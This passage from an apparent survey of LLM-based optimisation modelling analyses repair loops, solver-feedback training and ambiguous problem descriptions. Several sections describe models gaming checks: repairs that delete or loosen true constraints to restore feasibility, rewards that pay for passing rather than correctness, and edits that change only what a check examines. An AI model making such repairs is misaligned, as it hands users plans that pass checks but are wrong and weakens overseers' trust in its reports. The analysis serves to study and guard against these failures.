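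A repair loop can introduce a fault by responding to a false alarm. ReLoop's five per cent rule wrongly flags the faithful plant formulation with storage for 10,000 items. To pass, a revision could make each item take up 1,000 units of storage. The profit would stay at 780 but fall sharply when ReLoop cuts the storage capacity, so the formulation would pass. The revision would also limit the plant to ten items per shift, which would make the results wrong once the plant had enough machines and inspectors to produce more.

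### What a pass is worth after revision

In the earlier example, a check with 80% detection and 5% false alarms passed 65 of 100 formulations, and 88% of those were correct. Suppose the language model then revises the other 35 until each one passes, and half of them end up correct.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations | 60 | 74.5 |
| Formulations that pass | 65 | 100 |
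| Faulty formulations that pass | 8 | 25.5 |
| Share of passing formulations that are correct | 88% | 74.5% |

The user gets more correct formulations, but every one of them now passes, so the check no longer separates the good from the bad. In general, if a share w passes at the first attempt, a share q of those is correct, and a share r of the revised ones is correct, then

$$
P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = wq + (1-w)r .
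$$

Repair therefore makes a pass weaker evidence of correctness whenever revised formulations are correct less often than those that passed at once. A simple remedy is to record which formulations were revised, so that the user can send those to a person for review. In the example, formulations that passed without revision are still correct 88% of the time, compared with 50% for those that passed after revision.

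Trying again doesn't in itself weaken the pass. Suppose the language model discards each flagged formulation and writes a new one, which is correct with probability c. Among the new ones that pass, the share that is correct is

$$
\frac{0.95c}{0.95c + 0.20(1-c)} .
$$

If c is 60%, 88% of the passing formulations are correct, however many attempts it takes. But flagged problems tend to be harder, so c is usually lower for them. If c is 17%, only half of the passing formulations are correct.

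The feedback can also make faults harder to detect. If it states why a formulation failed, the language model can change the part that the check examines and leave the underlying error in place. With c at 30%, a fall in the detection rate on revised faults from 80% to 59% would mean that half of the passing formulations were correct. Measuring the detection rate on fresh formulations wouldn't reveal this drop.

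### What repair has achieved

A loop that responds only to crashes can fix only some failures, because most aren't coding errors. In OptiMUS, coding errors made up 21.0% of failures on NL4OPT, 24.9% on ComplexOR and 30.8% on NLP4LP. These results are apparently the source of the 21% to 31% range that Peran and colleagues credit to an earlier survey. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues counted coding errors after debugging, so the percentages cover only the crashes that the loop failed to fix. With debugging switched off, accuracy was 6.4 points lower on NL4OPT, 9.6 lower on ComplexOR and 13.4 lower on NLP4LP.

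Later studies agree that most remaining errors are not coding errors. In the consulting projects of *OR-License*, implementation and delivery was the largest category of error for only two of eleven language models. For Claude Opus 5, errors in static constraints alone made up 42.7% of all errors. *ORThought* (2025) found that constraints were the most error-prone part of the formulation with all three methods it examined. One of these, Reflexion, feeds execution results back to the language model. It produced considerably more code errors than ORThought's own method, so error messages don't reliably fix even coding errors.

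In its best-known result, ReLoop raised the share of Claude Opus 4.6's programs that returned a feasible solution from 72.1% to 100%, and the share with the right value from 22.6% to 31.1%. A better prompt produced most of the first gain and all of the second, before any repair. The table shows the results of each stage on RetailOpt-190.

| Stage | Claude: feasible solution | Claude: right value | DeepSeek-V3.2: feasible solution | DeepSeek-V3.2: right value |
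|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Structured prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| With repair of crashes and of infeasible or unbounded models | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| With repair after the five per cent rule | 100.0% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% |

Repair made twelve of Claude's visibly failing programs return a plan, but it did not increase the number of right answers. For DeepSeek, 84 more programs returned a plan and four more were right. A user who would have seen an error message now sees a plan that is probably wrong.

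Repair worked better on MAMO-ComplexLP, where the problems are shorter and the faults more local. With the structured prompt alone, Claude got 73.9% of them right. Repairing crashes and infeasible models raised this to 75.4%, and the five per cent rule raised it to 79.8%. The rule corrected eleven answers and made two correct ones wrong. Lian and colleagues conclude that repair succeeds when the test can detect the fault and the language model can correct it within the allowed attempts.

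*ORSMT* compared three repair methods on 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of right answers among outputs whose formulas and code match.

| Method | Right value | Formulas and code match | Right value among those that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.1% | 43.2% | 58.3% |
| ReLoop | 31.7% | 45.5% | 57.3% |
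| Opt-Verifier | 38.9% | 25.3% | 82.5% |
| *ORSMT* | 40.2% | 88.2% | 45.5% |

All three methods raised accuracy, and *ORSMT* raised it most. But *ORSMT* also more than doubled the share of outputs whose formulas and code match, and a match became weaker evidence of a right answer. Much of the increase in matches needed no language model. The program either generates new code from the formulas or copies the formulas from the code, so the two agree by construction. Of the 7,857 pairs it completed this way, 1,717 agree because neither version allows any decision.

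In IndustryOR problem 71, the code reverses the rule about boats and planes. The program can correct the code or copy the reversed rule into the formulas. Either repair passes every query that compares the code with the formulas, so the only way to tell which one to keep is to check the problem description.

The effect is clearest with a stronger starting system. When *ORSMT* added its method to OptiMind, the share of outputs that matched rose from 74.3% to 96.8%, a gain of 683 problems out of 3,034, but the number of right answers rose by only 19. The share of matching outputs that had the right answer fell from 74% to 65% after repair.

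Opt-Verifier's net gain in right answers was almost as large, but it made 511 of the 4,931 initially right answers wrong, about one in ten. It corrected 2,650 wrong answers. The paper lists only 2,139 as newly correct because it subtracts the 511.

Better first attempts left Opt-Verifier less to correct. It raised the number of right answers from 213 to 1,199 for the smallest generator. The number fell from 1,326 to 1,321 for the second-largest and rose from 1,453 to 1,509 for the largest. When most first attempts are right, a reviewer that raises many false alarms mostly sends correct work back for revision.

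### Repairing infeasible models

*ORLoopBench* measures how well language models restore feasibility to 5,362 broken LPs and MILPs. After each change, the solver runs again and returns a new IIS. A small model trained for the task restored 95.3% of the LPs within five changes, compared with 92.4% for leading commercial models. The researchers also found that when a language model rewrote the whole program instead of editing it, the new MILP could be feasible but solve the wrong problem.

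In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) tested repaired models after they became feasible again. They took correct supply-chain models, typically with 60 to 350 constraints, and inserted one fault in each, such as an understated capacity or a wrong delivery time. The language model could query the IIS, change numbers, and relax or delete constraints. Once the solver found an optimal plan, a program ran up to five operational checks, such as whether orders swing wildly from one period to the next.

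On average, 22 commercial and open models restored feasibility in only 27.6% of cases, and about one in four of those repairs failed the operational checks. Three models failed mainly because they didn't follow the required output format. Excluding those three, about 13% of the repairs failed the checks. A typical absurd repair would relax a capacity limit until one stage of the supply chain could order ten times what it can physically handle.

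Passing the operational checks doesn't prove that a repair is right either, because they mostly test general properties of a sensible plan. A repair that deleted a real but unusual requirement could pass them all.

### Training on solver feedback

Solver feedback can also train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any trick that makes a formulation pass can then earn a reward, and the model may learn to use it on new problems.

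OptiRepair's scoring scheme rewards repairs that make a model feasible even if they don't make it correct. An episode scores 150 points if the repaired model is feasible and passes the operational checks, 75 if it is feasible but fails them, and −50 if it is still infeasible. An agent that can't find the fault can therefore gain 125 points by deleting the constraints that make the model infeasible. Ao and colleagues trained separate models for restoring feasibility and for making the plan sensible, partly because a single model could restore feasibility by deleting cost constraints.

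Half of the first model's training score depends on the solver's status. Most of the other half rewards the model for working on constraints in the IIS, and it loses 20 points for editing anything outside the IIS. This scoring discourages indirect fixes, but it wouldn't protect the plant's inspection limit, which is correct and in the IIS. For two difficult kinds of fault, the researchers also removed training examples that restored feasibility but failed the operational checks, and used correct repairs instead.

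The trained pair restored feasibility in 97.2% of cases and produced a plan that passed the operational checks in 81.7%, compared with 42.2% for the best untrained model. One comparison in the paper bears on whether the first model learned to restore feasibility with repairs that don't make sense. When Claude Opus 4.5 handled the second stage, 90.5% of the formulations that Claude had made feasible went on to pass the operational checks, compared with 71% of those that the trained model had made feasible. Training on the solver's status could explain this gap if it encouraged careless repairs. But the trained model restored almost three times as many formulations, including many hard ones, so the gap may instead come from the difficulty of the cases.

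The best-known example for writing formulations is *Solver-Informed RL*, by Chen, Xia and colleagues, which also introduced the weighted vote. Its rewards are based on what the solver returns when it runs the generated code. Peran and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version beat DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most benchmarks. In Lian and colleagues' tests, it was right on 53.2% of MAMO-ComplexLP and 40.0% of IndustryOR, but none of the programs it wrote from a direct prompt returned a feasible solution on RetailOpt-190.

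A model that had learned only to write code that runs would show the opposite pattern, with many feasible solutions but few correct ones. The trained model's failure on RetailOpt-190 therefore looks more like a lack of ability on long problems than like a learned way to satisfy its reward without modelling the problem. None of these tests was designed to detect that behaviour, so its extent remains unknown.

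Rewarding the right optimal value is stricter than rewarding code that runs, but a formulation like the plant example, with its invented cap, would still get the full reward. In Luo and colleagues' routing experiments, adding plan tests to the reward raised final accuracy, which suggests that this gap matters. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* also uses solver-verified problems and rewards. Its model leads on a benchmark kept out of training, which is evidence that such rewards can teach real modelling. However, that benchmark also compares optimal values, so it can't show whether the constraints are faithful.

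Zhu and colleagues reward agreement between solver results and also compare the formulations themselves. They use one formulation from the largest group with matching results as a stand-in for the right answer, and check the variables, constraints and objective of each of the others against it. The language model then learns to correct only the parts that differ. This feedback is much more precise than a single score, whether or not the majority is right.

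### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to keep one check out of the repair loop. Suppose a second check, which also catches 80% of faulty formulations and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, examines the 100 repaired formulations from the earlier example. If it misses faults independently of the first check, 93% of the formulations that pass it are correct, compared with 74.5% before. This advantage disappears if the system uses the second check's objections to revise the formulations again, because that check is then part of the loop.

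The *ORSMT* comparison fits this reasoning. Opt-Verifier doesn't try to make formulas and code match, and when they did match in its outputs, the answer was right 82.5% of the time. In *ORSMT*'s own outputs, where matching was the goal, the figure was 45.5%. The outputs that still matched after Opt-Verifier's revisions may also have come from easier problems, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the loop alone.

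Protecting constraints from deletion would rule out two of the plant's bad repairs, but not the one that raises the inspection limit to nine hours. Banning all loosening of constraints would rule that out too, but it would also block the correct repair in the surplus problem. It seems better to let the language model loosen a constraint only if it can cite a passage or a figure that justifies the change, though none of these studies tested such a rule. ReLoop's ban on overwriting data is easier to defend, because there is no reason to change the client's figures when repairing the formulation.

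ReLoop also undoes any repair that moves the optimal value by more than 4%. This prevents large accidents but also blocks good repairs. If the plant's formulation omits the inspection limit, the 5% rule flags it. Adding the limit lowers the profit by 13%, from 900 to 780 dollars, so the published procedure would discard the correct repair and return the faulty formulation. Adding a missing constraint that matters will often move the value this much.

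Repair loops commonly limit the number of attempts. ReLoop allows three, and OptiRepair allows 20 steps to restore feasibility and three more rounds for the operational checks. A limit saves time and leaves some formulations flagged, which is useful information. But in OptiMUS, allowing more calls to the agents raised accuracy on the two harder benchmarks, so a very low limit can reduce accuracy. A limit also makes a pass more reliable only if later attempts are worse than earlier ones, as the fresh-attempt calculation shows.

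A revision can break something that was right, so every check needs to be rerun after each one. *ORSMT* examined 951 programs before and after revision. In 256 of them, the constraints originally matched the written formulas. Of those 256, 116 no longer matched after revision by *ORSMT*'s own method, 150 after revision by ReLoop's and 161 after revision by Opt-Verifier's. Some of these changes may have corrected an error that the program shared with the formulas, but a system that reran only the failed check wouldn't detect any of them.

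*ORSMT* adopts a revision only if it passes every required check. If the solver can't decide a required query, the original stays. A stricter version, certified voting, also requires at least two candidates to produce the same verified value. Of the 1,905 outputs whose formulas and code had differed, 50.9% were correct and had matching formulas and code after voting. With a single revision and no voting or review of the source text, the figure was 46.4%. Opt-Verifier reached 49.4%, and its difference from voting could be due to chance.

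For its main results, *ORSMT* used a third rule, protected selection, which keeps the original answer whenever it is a finite number. The rule therefore couldn't lose any of the 4,931 right answers, but it also kept every wrong answer that was a finite number. All 2,378 new right answers came from outputs that originally had no finite answer. The rule suits a system that mostly crashes when it fails, but it can't correct the answers from silent errors, because those are always finite.

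A review against the source text can catch some of those errors. *ORSMT* had a language model compare each constraint with the description, and adopted 231 revisions after a recheck. Of those 231 formulations, 134 gave the right value before revision and 174 did afterwards. This is a clear gain, though more than half of the revisions replaced a formulation that already gave the right value.

The user should also see what changed. *ORPilot* proposes translating the IIS into business terms, such as that a weekly production capacity conflicts with the minimum demand in week 3 and one of them must be relaxed. The plant's manager would read that the contract for nine items conflicts with eight hours of inspection, and could reply that the contract is for six. A list of changes would also help after a successful repair, since "inspection limit deleted" is hard to overlook. None of these studies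 measured how often users catch a bad repair this way.

Small revisions are easier to read and less likely to cause new faults. In OptiLoop, where a supplier's formulation is used to negotiate with a trusted one, Xu and colleagues keep code fixes minimal and rewrite the formulation only when the evidence points to a structural error. That evidence comes from how the formulation responds to prices, so the language model receives more information than the fact that its code failed. Together with lessons from earlier scenarios, this approach raised the share of correct objectives by 27 points, one of the largest gains among these repair systems. SAC-Opt's correction loop, which rewrites only the requirements whose back-translation differs from the original, also raised accuracy on every benchmark. A company can keep most of these gains and still know which answers to trust if it can send revised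 formulations to a separate second check.

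## When the description does not settle what was meant

Even a second check outside the repair loop can only compare a formulation with what the user wrote. Suppose two managers run different plants but describe them in the same words, T, and a formulation F models the first plant correctly but not the second. A check that receives only T and F has the same input in both cases, so it returns the same verdict for both managers, which is wrong for one of them.

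Adding randomness doesn't change this. If the check is a language model that flags F with probability p, the first manager gets a false alarm with probability p and the second gets an undetected fault with probability 1 − p:

$$
P(\text{false alarm}) + P(\text{miss}) = p + (1 - p) = 1 .
$$

On this pair of plants, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the check does no better than a coin toss.

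More computation doesn't help either. The check could write and solve a thousand more formulations on changed data, but it would derive everything from T and F, which are the same for both managers. Knowing what people usually mean helps only on average. If 70% of the managers who would write T run a plant of the first kind, a check can be right for 70% of them by always assuming that kind, and no check with the same input can do better. A check can improve on that only with information that differs between the plants, such as a manager's answer to a question or last week's production records.

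A check can also give a third verdict, that the description does not settle the point. That verdict is correct for both managers, but someone still has to supply the missing fact.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports a similar limit for prompts in general. Leaving out details greatly lowered performance, and little of the loss could be recovered without information only the user had. When language models asked for the missing information, their pass rate on a set of incompletely described programming tasks rose by 33 points.

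### Three plants with one description

The plant description is ambiguous in this way. Zadorojniy and colleagues write that the plant works eight-hour shifts, each item needs an hour at "assembly and inspection benches", and the machines have ten hours available "each day". They don't give the number of benches or shifts per day. The formulation assumes that the benches handle one item at a time and that a single shift can use all ten machine-hours.

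| The actual plant | Inspection hours per shift | Machine-hours per shift | Best plan per shift | Profit per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bench, one shift a day | 8 | 10 | (2, 6) | 780 |
| Two benches, one shift a day | 16 | 10 | (0, 10) | 900 |
| One bench, two shifts that share the machine-hours equally | 8 | 5 | (0, 5) | 450 |

If the plant has two benches, the right plan is (0, 10), which other checks rejected because it needs ten inspection hours. The formulation that omits the inspection limit finds this plan, while the supposedly faithful one loses 120 dollars a shift. If the plant runs two shifts, the plan (2, 6) uses the whole day's machine time in the first shift and leaves none for the second.

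Tests with known answers have the same problem if the person who writes them works only from the description. At profits of 60 and 90 dollars, eight brackets is the right answer for a plant with one bench, but a plant with two could make ten. The test adds new information only if its answer comes from someone who knows the plant.

Zadorojniy and colleagues excluded three of their 100 benchmark problems as ambiguous, yet used the plant as an example of a problem with a known correct formulation. Gaps like these are easy to miss when one reading comes to mind immediately, so they probably occur in more than three in 100 problems.

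### What descriptions leave open

Some phrases have more than one reasonable reading. In OptiLoop, the system that tests a supplier's formulation by negotiating with it, 14 of 200 runs still failed after all the checks and repairs. Xu and colleagues name ambiguous descriptions as one of three causes. In one scenario, shipping costs $1.50 per unit, but "when a lane gets busy the cost goes up", with a congestion factor of 0.02 per unit squared. The language model often treated this factor as a fixed surcharge, and about 30% of the scenario's runs failed.

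The reference formulation for that scenario squares the shipments of each product separately. If a lane carries 50 units of each of two products, congestion adds 2 × 0.02 × 50² = 100 dollars. A reader might equally think that congestion depends on the lane's total traffic, which would add 0.02 × 100² = 200 dollars. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the negotiation can expose odd behaviour but can't always show which reading the business intended.

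Writers also omit what seems obvious. The descriptions in *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems, deliberately leave out properties that a reader can infer from the context, such as that physical quantities can't be negative. A language model can often supply such rules, or recover them from the standard problem type, as Liu and colleagues do. But some rules are obvious only to people who work in the organisation. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose staff all know that its vans hold at most 60 crates, although the limit isn't recorded anywhere.

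A description may also omit the priorities between goals. The plant's manager may want a high profit and also want to keep the customers who buy housings. Each housing beyond two displaces two brackets, which reduces profit by 60 dollars. The description doesn't specify how many of these extra housings the manager would accept.

Finally, the description may be wrong. Tang and colleagues give the example of a record that still lists a worker for routine nursing checks after the worker's certificate has lapsed. The plant's manager could write "ten machine-hours" out of habit on a day when a repair leaves only eight. With eight hours, the best plan would be eight brackets, worth 720 dollars, and the plan (2, 6) would be impossible.

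Comparing several formulations reveals some of these gaps but not others.

| What is open | Example in the plant | Do formulations disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of a phrase | Whether "benches" means that two items can go through inspection at once | Yes, if the language models don't all choose the same reading |
| A rule that outsiders can infer | Production can't be negative | Yes, if only some formulations include it and it affects the answer |
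| A rule that only insiders know | Six finished items fill the evening van | No |
| Priorities between goals | How much profit to give up for another housing | Only if the formulations weigh the goals differently |
| A false statement | Ten machine-hours on a day with eight | No |

Disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask the user for clarification, but agreement doesn't show that the description is complete, and the language models may share a misreading. If the description omits a rule that only insiders know, or contains a false statement, a formulation can pass every check that starts from the text and still be wrong. Its back-translation matches, it responds correctly to changes in the data, and its plan meets every stated requirement.

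### Half a housing

The most common dispute of this kind is over whether variables must be whole numbers. Most of the wrong accusations by language-model reviewers on Li and Hai's panel concerned formulations that allowed fractions where the reference did too. Zadorojniy and colleagues, by contrast, judged a formulation faulty because it allowed fractions. Whether fractions are acceptable depends on the problem, and a short description often leaves this unclear.

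Systems handle this ambiguity by adopting a default. The prompt in *SemOPT* requires whole numbers for people and other countable things, and allows fractions for rates and amounts. This default is usually safe for a single shift, but a plan for a typical shift may describe an average over many shifts. In that case, making two and a half housings per shift means starting the third in one shift and finishing it in the next.

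The choice has no effect on the plant at its original profits, but it matters with two shifts a day and profits of 140 dollars per housing and 60 per bracket. If fractions are allowed, the best plan for five machine-hours is 2.5 housings, worth 350 dollars. If only whole units are allowed, the best plan is two housings and a bracket, worth 340 dollars. Rounding 2.5 housings doesn't give this plan, because three housings need six machine-hours and two housings alone earn only 280 dollars.

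A reviewer can only guess whether the formulation is right in this case. The manager could resolve this by saying whether the next shift can finish a half-made housing. A system could first solve the problem under both readings and ask the manager only if the plans differ.

### Listing the assumptions

The easiest remedy is to have the language model write down what it assumed. Before any formulas are written, *SemOPT* prompts the model to list assumptions that clarify ambiguities or implicit logic, and gives "X must be non-negative" as an example.

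A useful list for the plant would have four entries: the benches handle one item at a time, there is one shift a day, unfinished items carry over to the next shift, and profit is the only goal. The manager could read it in a few seconds and correct it without knowing any mathematics. The list adds a few lines to a prompt and needs no extra solver runs.

The list can include only the assumptions that the language model identified. If the model doesn't identify the possibility of a second bench, the first entry will be missing. If the list is too long, a manager who has read ten statements such as "production can't be negative" may skip the eleventh. It would help to start with the assumptions whose alternatives lead to a different plan, and to leave out those that nobody would dispute.

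### Asking before modelling

Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, give an exact definition of a complete description. Let P be everything the user has written so far and 𝓑(P) the set of plausible ways to fill in the rest. Each completion c leads to a formulation with some structure φ(P, c), meaning its variables, constraints and objective. The description is complete if

$$
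\big|\{\varphi(P, c) : c \in \mathcal{B}(P)\}\big| = 1 ,
$$

so that every plausible completion leads to the same structure. The difficulty lies in 𝓑(P), since someone has to think of the completions. A second bench that nobody considers isn't in the set.

To measure how well language models find such gaps, Ge and colleagues took complete problem descriptions and hid about half of the facts about goals, rules and assumptions, but left the numbers in place. For example, a description might give a demand of 1,000 units without stating whether customers will wait for late deliveries. The resulting benchmark, OR-Clarify, has 178 hidden requirements across 100 cases. A simulated user is given the hidden facts but answers only the question put to it. The language model gets credit for a requirement only if it asks specifically about that requirement before declaring that it is ready to write the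 formulation.

With ordinary prompting, four language models recovered all the important requirements in 43% to 58% of runs, after asking two to four questions on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. The models also treated some hidden requirements as settled without confirming them. They made 0.42 to 0.71 of these silent assumptions per run, or roughly a quarter to two fifths of the 1.78 hidden requirements in the average case.

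Ge and colleagues' own method, InterOPT, keeps a list of open points. In each round, the language model adds up to three new points, decides whether to continue, writes three questions about points on the list and selects one. The table compares InterOPT with other methods, all using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Form of question | Method | All important requirements recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
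|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Ordinary prompt | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open | Interview adapted from ORPilot | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Multiple choice | Ordinary prompt | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

InterOPT gained 17 points with multiple-choice questions but asked four times as many questions, and a busy manager may not answer ten. With open questions, it stopped too early in 203 of 500 runs. The adapted ORPilot interview did better with about the same number of questions, so the list of open points isn't clearly the best approach.

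The multiple-choice versions in the table always let the user reject the three options and answer freely. In the ordinary version, none of the options fitted in 132 of 1,129 answers (12%). A variant that forced the simulated user to pick the closest option recovered the important requirements in only 44.7% of runs. In practice, a forced choice could also put a false statement into the description.

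Numbers missing from the description need a different method. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, have a language model write the code first and then compare the numbers in the code with those in the text. If a number in the code isn't in the text, the language model must have guessed it, so the system asks the user about it.

Sadeghi and colleagues tested this on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, in which they replaced important figures with phrases such as "a certain rate". Without questions, the share of answers with the right value ranged from 5.6% to 34.2% across the benchmarks. With questions, it ranged from 27.0% to 87.6%, and the system asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem. The simulated user was unrealistically helpful, because it revealed the exact figure even when the system asked only whether the figure was above some threshold.

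Asking questions can't make up for poor modelling. Even with the full description, the system reached the right value on only 46.0% of problems in ComplexLP, the hardest of the seven sets. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the code instead, accuracy fell by 28 to 55 points on the benchmarks reported.

SAILOR would probably not ask about the plant's benches. If the text gives the shift as "8 hours", the 8 in x + y ≤ 8 counts as a known number, and the code has no separate number for the assumption that there is one bench.

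### Questions that change the plan

A short list of questions is useful only if it includes the right ones. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by how much a user could lose by not knowing it. The loss ℓ of a plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if the plan is impossible. For an unknown fact h, they find the plan whose worse case is least bad:

$$
\Delta_h = \min_{x} \max\{\ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is false}),\; \ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is true})\} .
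$$

Suppose the plant runs one shift a day and h is "there is a second bench". Any plan that is possible with or without it earns at most 780 dollars, while the best plan with two benches earns 900, so Δ is 120/900, or 13%. Suppose instead that there is one bench and the unknown is whether two shifts share the machine-hours. Any plan that is possible either way earns at most 450 dollars, while the best plan with one shift earns 780, so Δ is 330/780, or 42%. Because this Δ is larger, the system should ask about the shifts first.

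The answer to one question can make the other unnecessary. With two shifts, the machines limit each shift to five items, which one bench can easily inspect. A second bench would then change nothing, so its Δ falls to zero.

A fact can also change the profit without changing the plan. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a candy maker blends ingredients, and using the correct price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend is the same at either price, so Δ is zero, but a user who wants a profit forecast would still need to know the price.

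These values hold only for the current data. Whether the plant has a cap of six brackets makes no difference at today's profits, but at profits of 60 and 90 dollars, Δ is 8%. A firm that will reuse the formulation every week should therefore ask more questions than one that needs a single plan.

Tang and colleagues used this measure to build Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. Most facts that change the plan have a similar-sounding counterpart that doesn't. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which doesn't.

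When four language models received every fact at the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. When they had to ask for facts, 58% to 98% were. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about eight questions per task. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes that did not. On the 17 larger tasks with exact values, they learned both kinds at about the same rate, so they were poor at identifying which facts would change the plan.

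Ask2Decide is harder than an ordinary conversation because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific objects. Asking "any other constraints?" therefore gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher might respond by mentioning a driver who has to leave early.

Tang and colleagues suggest that a solver could rank candidate questions by their effect on the plan, but they didn't test this. SAILOR already ranks questions partly by how strongly each number affects the solution, with no clear benefit. Its average accuracy was 66.4% with the ranking and 66.1% without it. But SAILOR could ask up to 30 questions and rarely needed more than a few, so it could ask about nearly everything in any order. A ranking should matter more when the user will answer only two or three questions.

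### Showing plans that tell the readings apart

A manager who can't answer a question about constraints may still recognise an impossible plan. The system can therefore look for plans that are feasible under some readings of the description but not others, and show them to the manager. The queries that search for differences between two formulations already produce such plans. In the plant example, two plans are enough to identify the intended reading.

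| The actual plant | Ten brackets in every shift | Two housings and six brackets in every shift |
|---|---|---|
| One bench, one shift a day | Impossible | Possible |
| Two benches, one shift a day | Possible | Possible |
| One bench, two shifts a day | Impossible | Impossible |

The user can also start the comparison. *OptiChat* answers "why not" questions by forcing the suggested decision into the formulation and solving it again. If the plant's manager asked why the plan doesn't include ten brackets, the system would find that the formulation has only eight inspection hours. The manager could then mention the second bench, which is missing from the description.

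When priorities are unclear, both plans may be possible and the user has to choose between them. The system could offer the manager two housings and six brackets for a profit of 780 dollars, or three housings and four brackets for 720. Choosing the second would show that another housing is worth at least 60 dollars to the manager on top of its own profit, a figure few people could give if asked directly.

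*Let's Have a Conversation* tests this approach on start times for ten San Francisco schools. Each school gets one of three times, which allows 59,049 schedules. The goals are to spread students across the three times, so that the district needs fewer buses, and to change current times as little as possible. Language models played parents, principals and transport staff, each with a private scoring of the schedules. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, these simulated people ended with their best possible schedule 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange. The single exchange did worse even when the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at once.

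These simulated people had a tool that evaluated each proposed schedule, so they could always tell whether it suited them. Real users may find a plan hard to judge, especially if it has hundreds of entries or departs from their habits. They may also not know something the system needs to know. In one of the paper's example conversations, the agent asked a principal whether any schools shared bus routes, and the principal didn't know. That question should go to whoever plans the buses.

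People who know that a plan is wrong don't always explain why. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, and showed them the hidden facts and an automatic check of each plan. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A system that responds to a bare "no" by trying another plan is repeating the repair loop, with the user doing the checking. It would do better to ask which part of the plan can't work.

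The manager's approval can also be misleading. If the plant has two benches, the manager can correctly confirm that it can make two housings and six brackets, and still lose 120 dollars every shift. To prevent this, the system also has to show the plan for ten brackets, which it can do only if a person or program has identified the possibility of a second bench.
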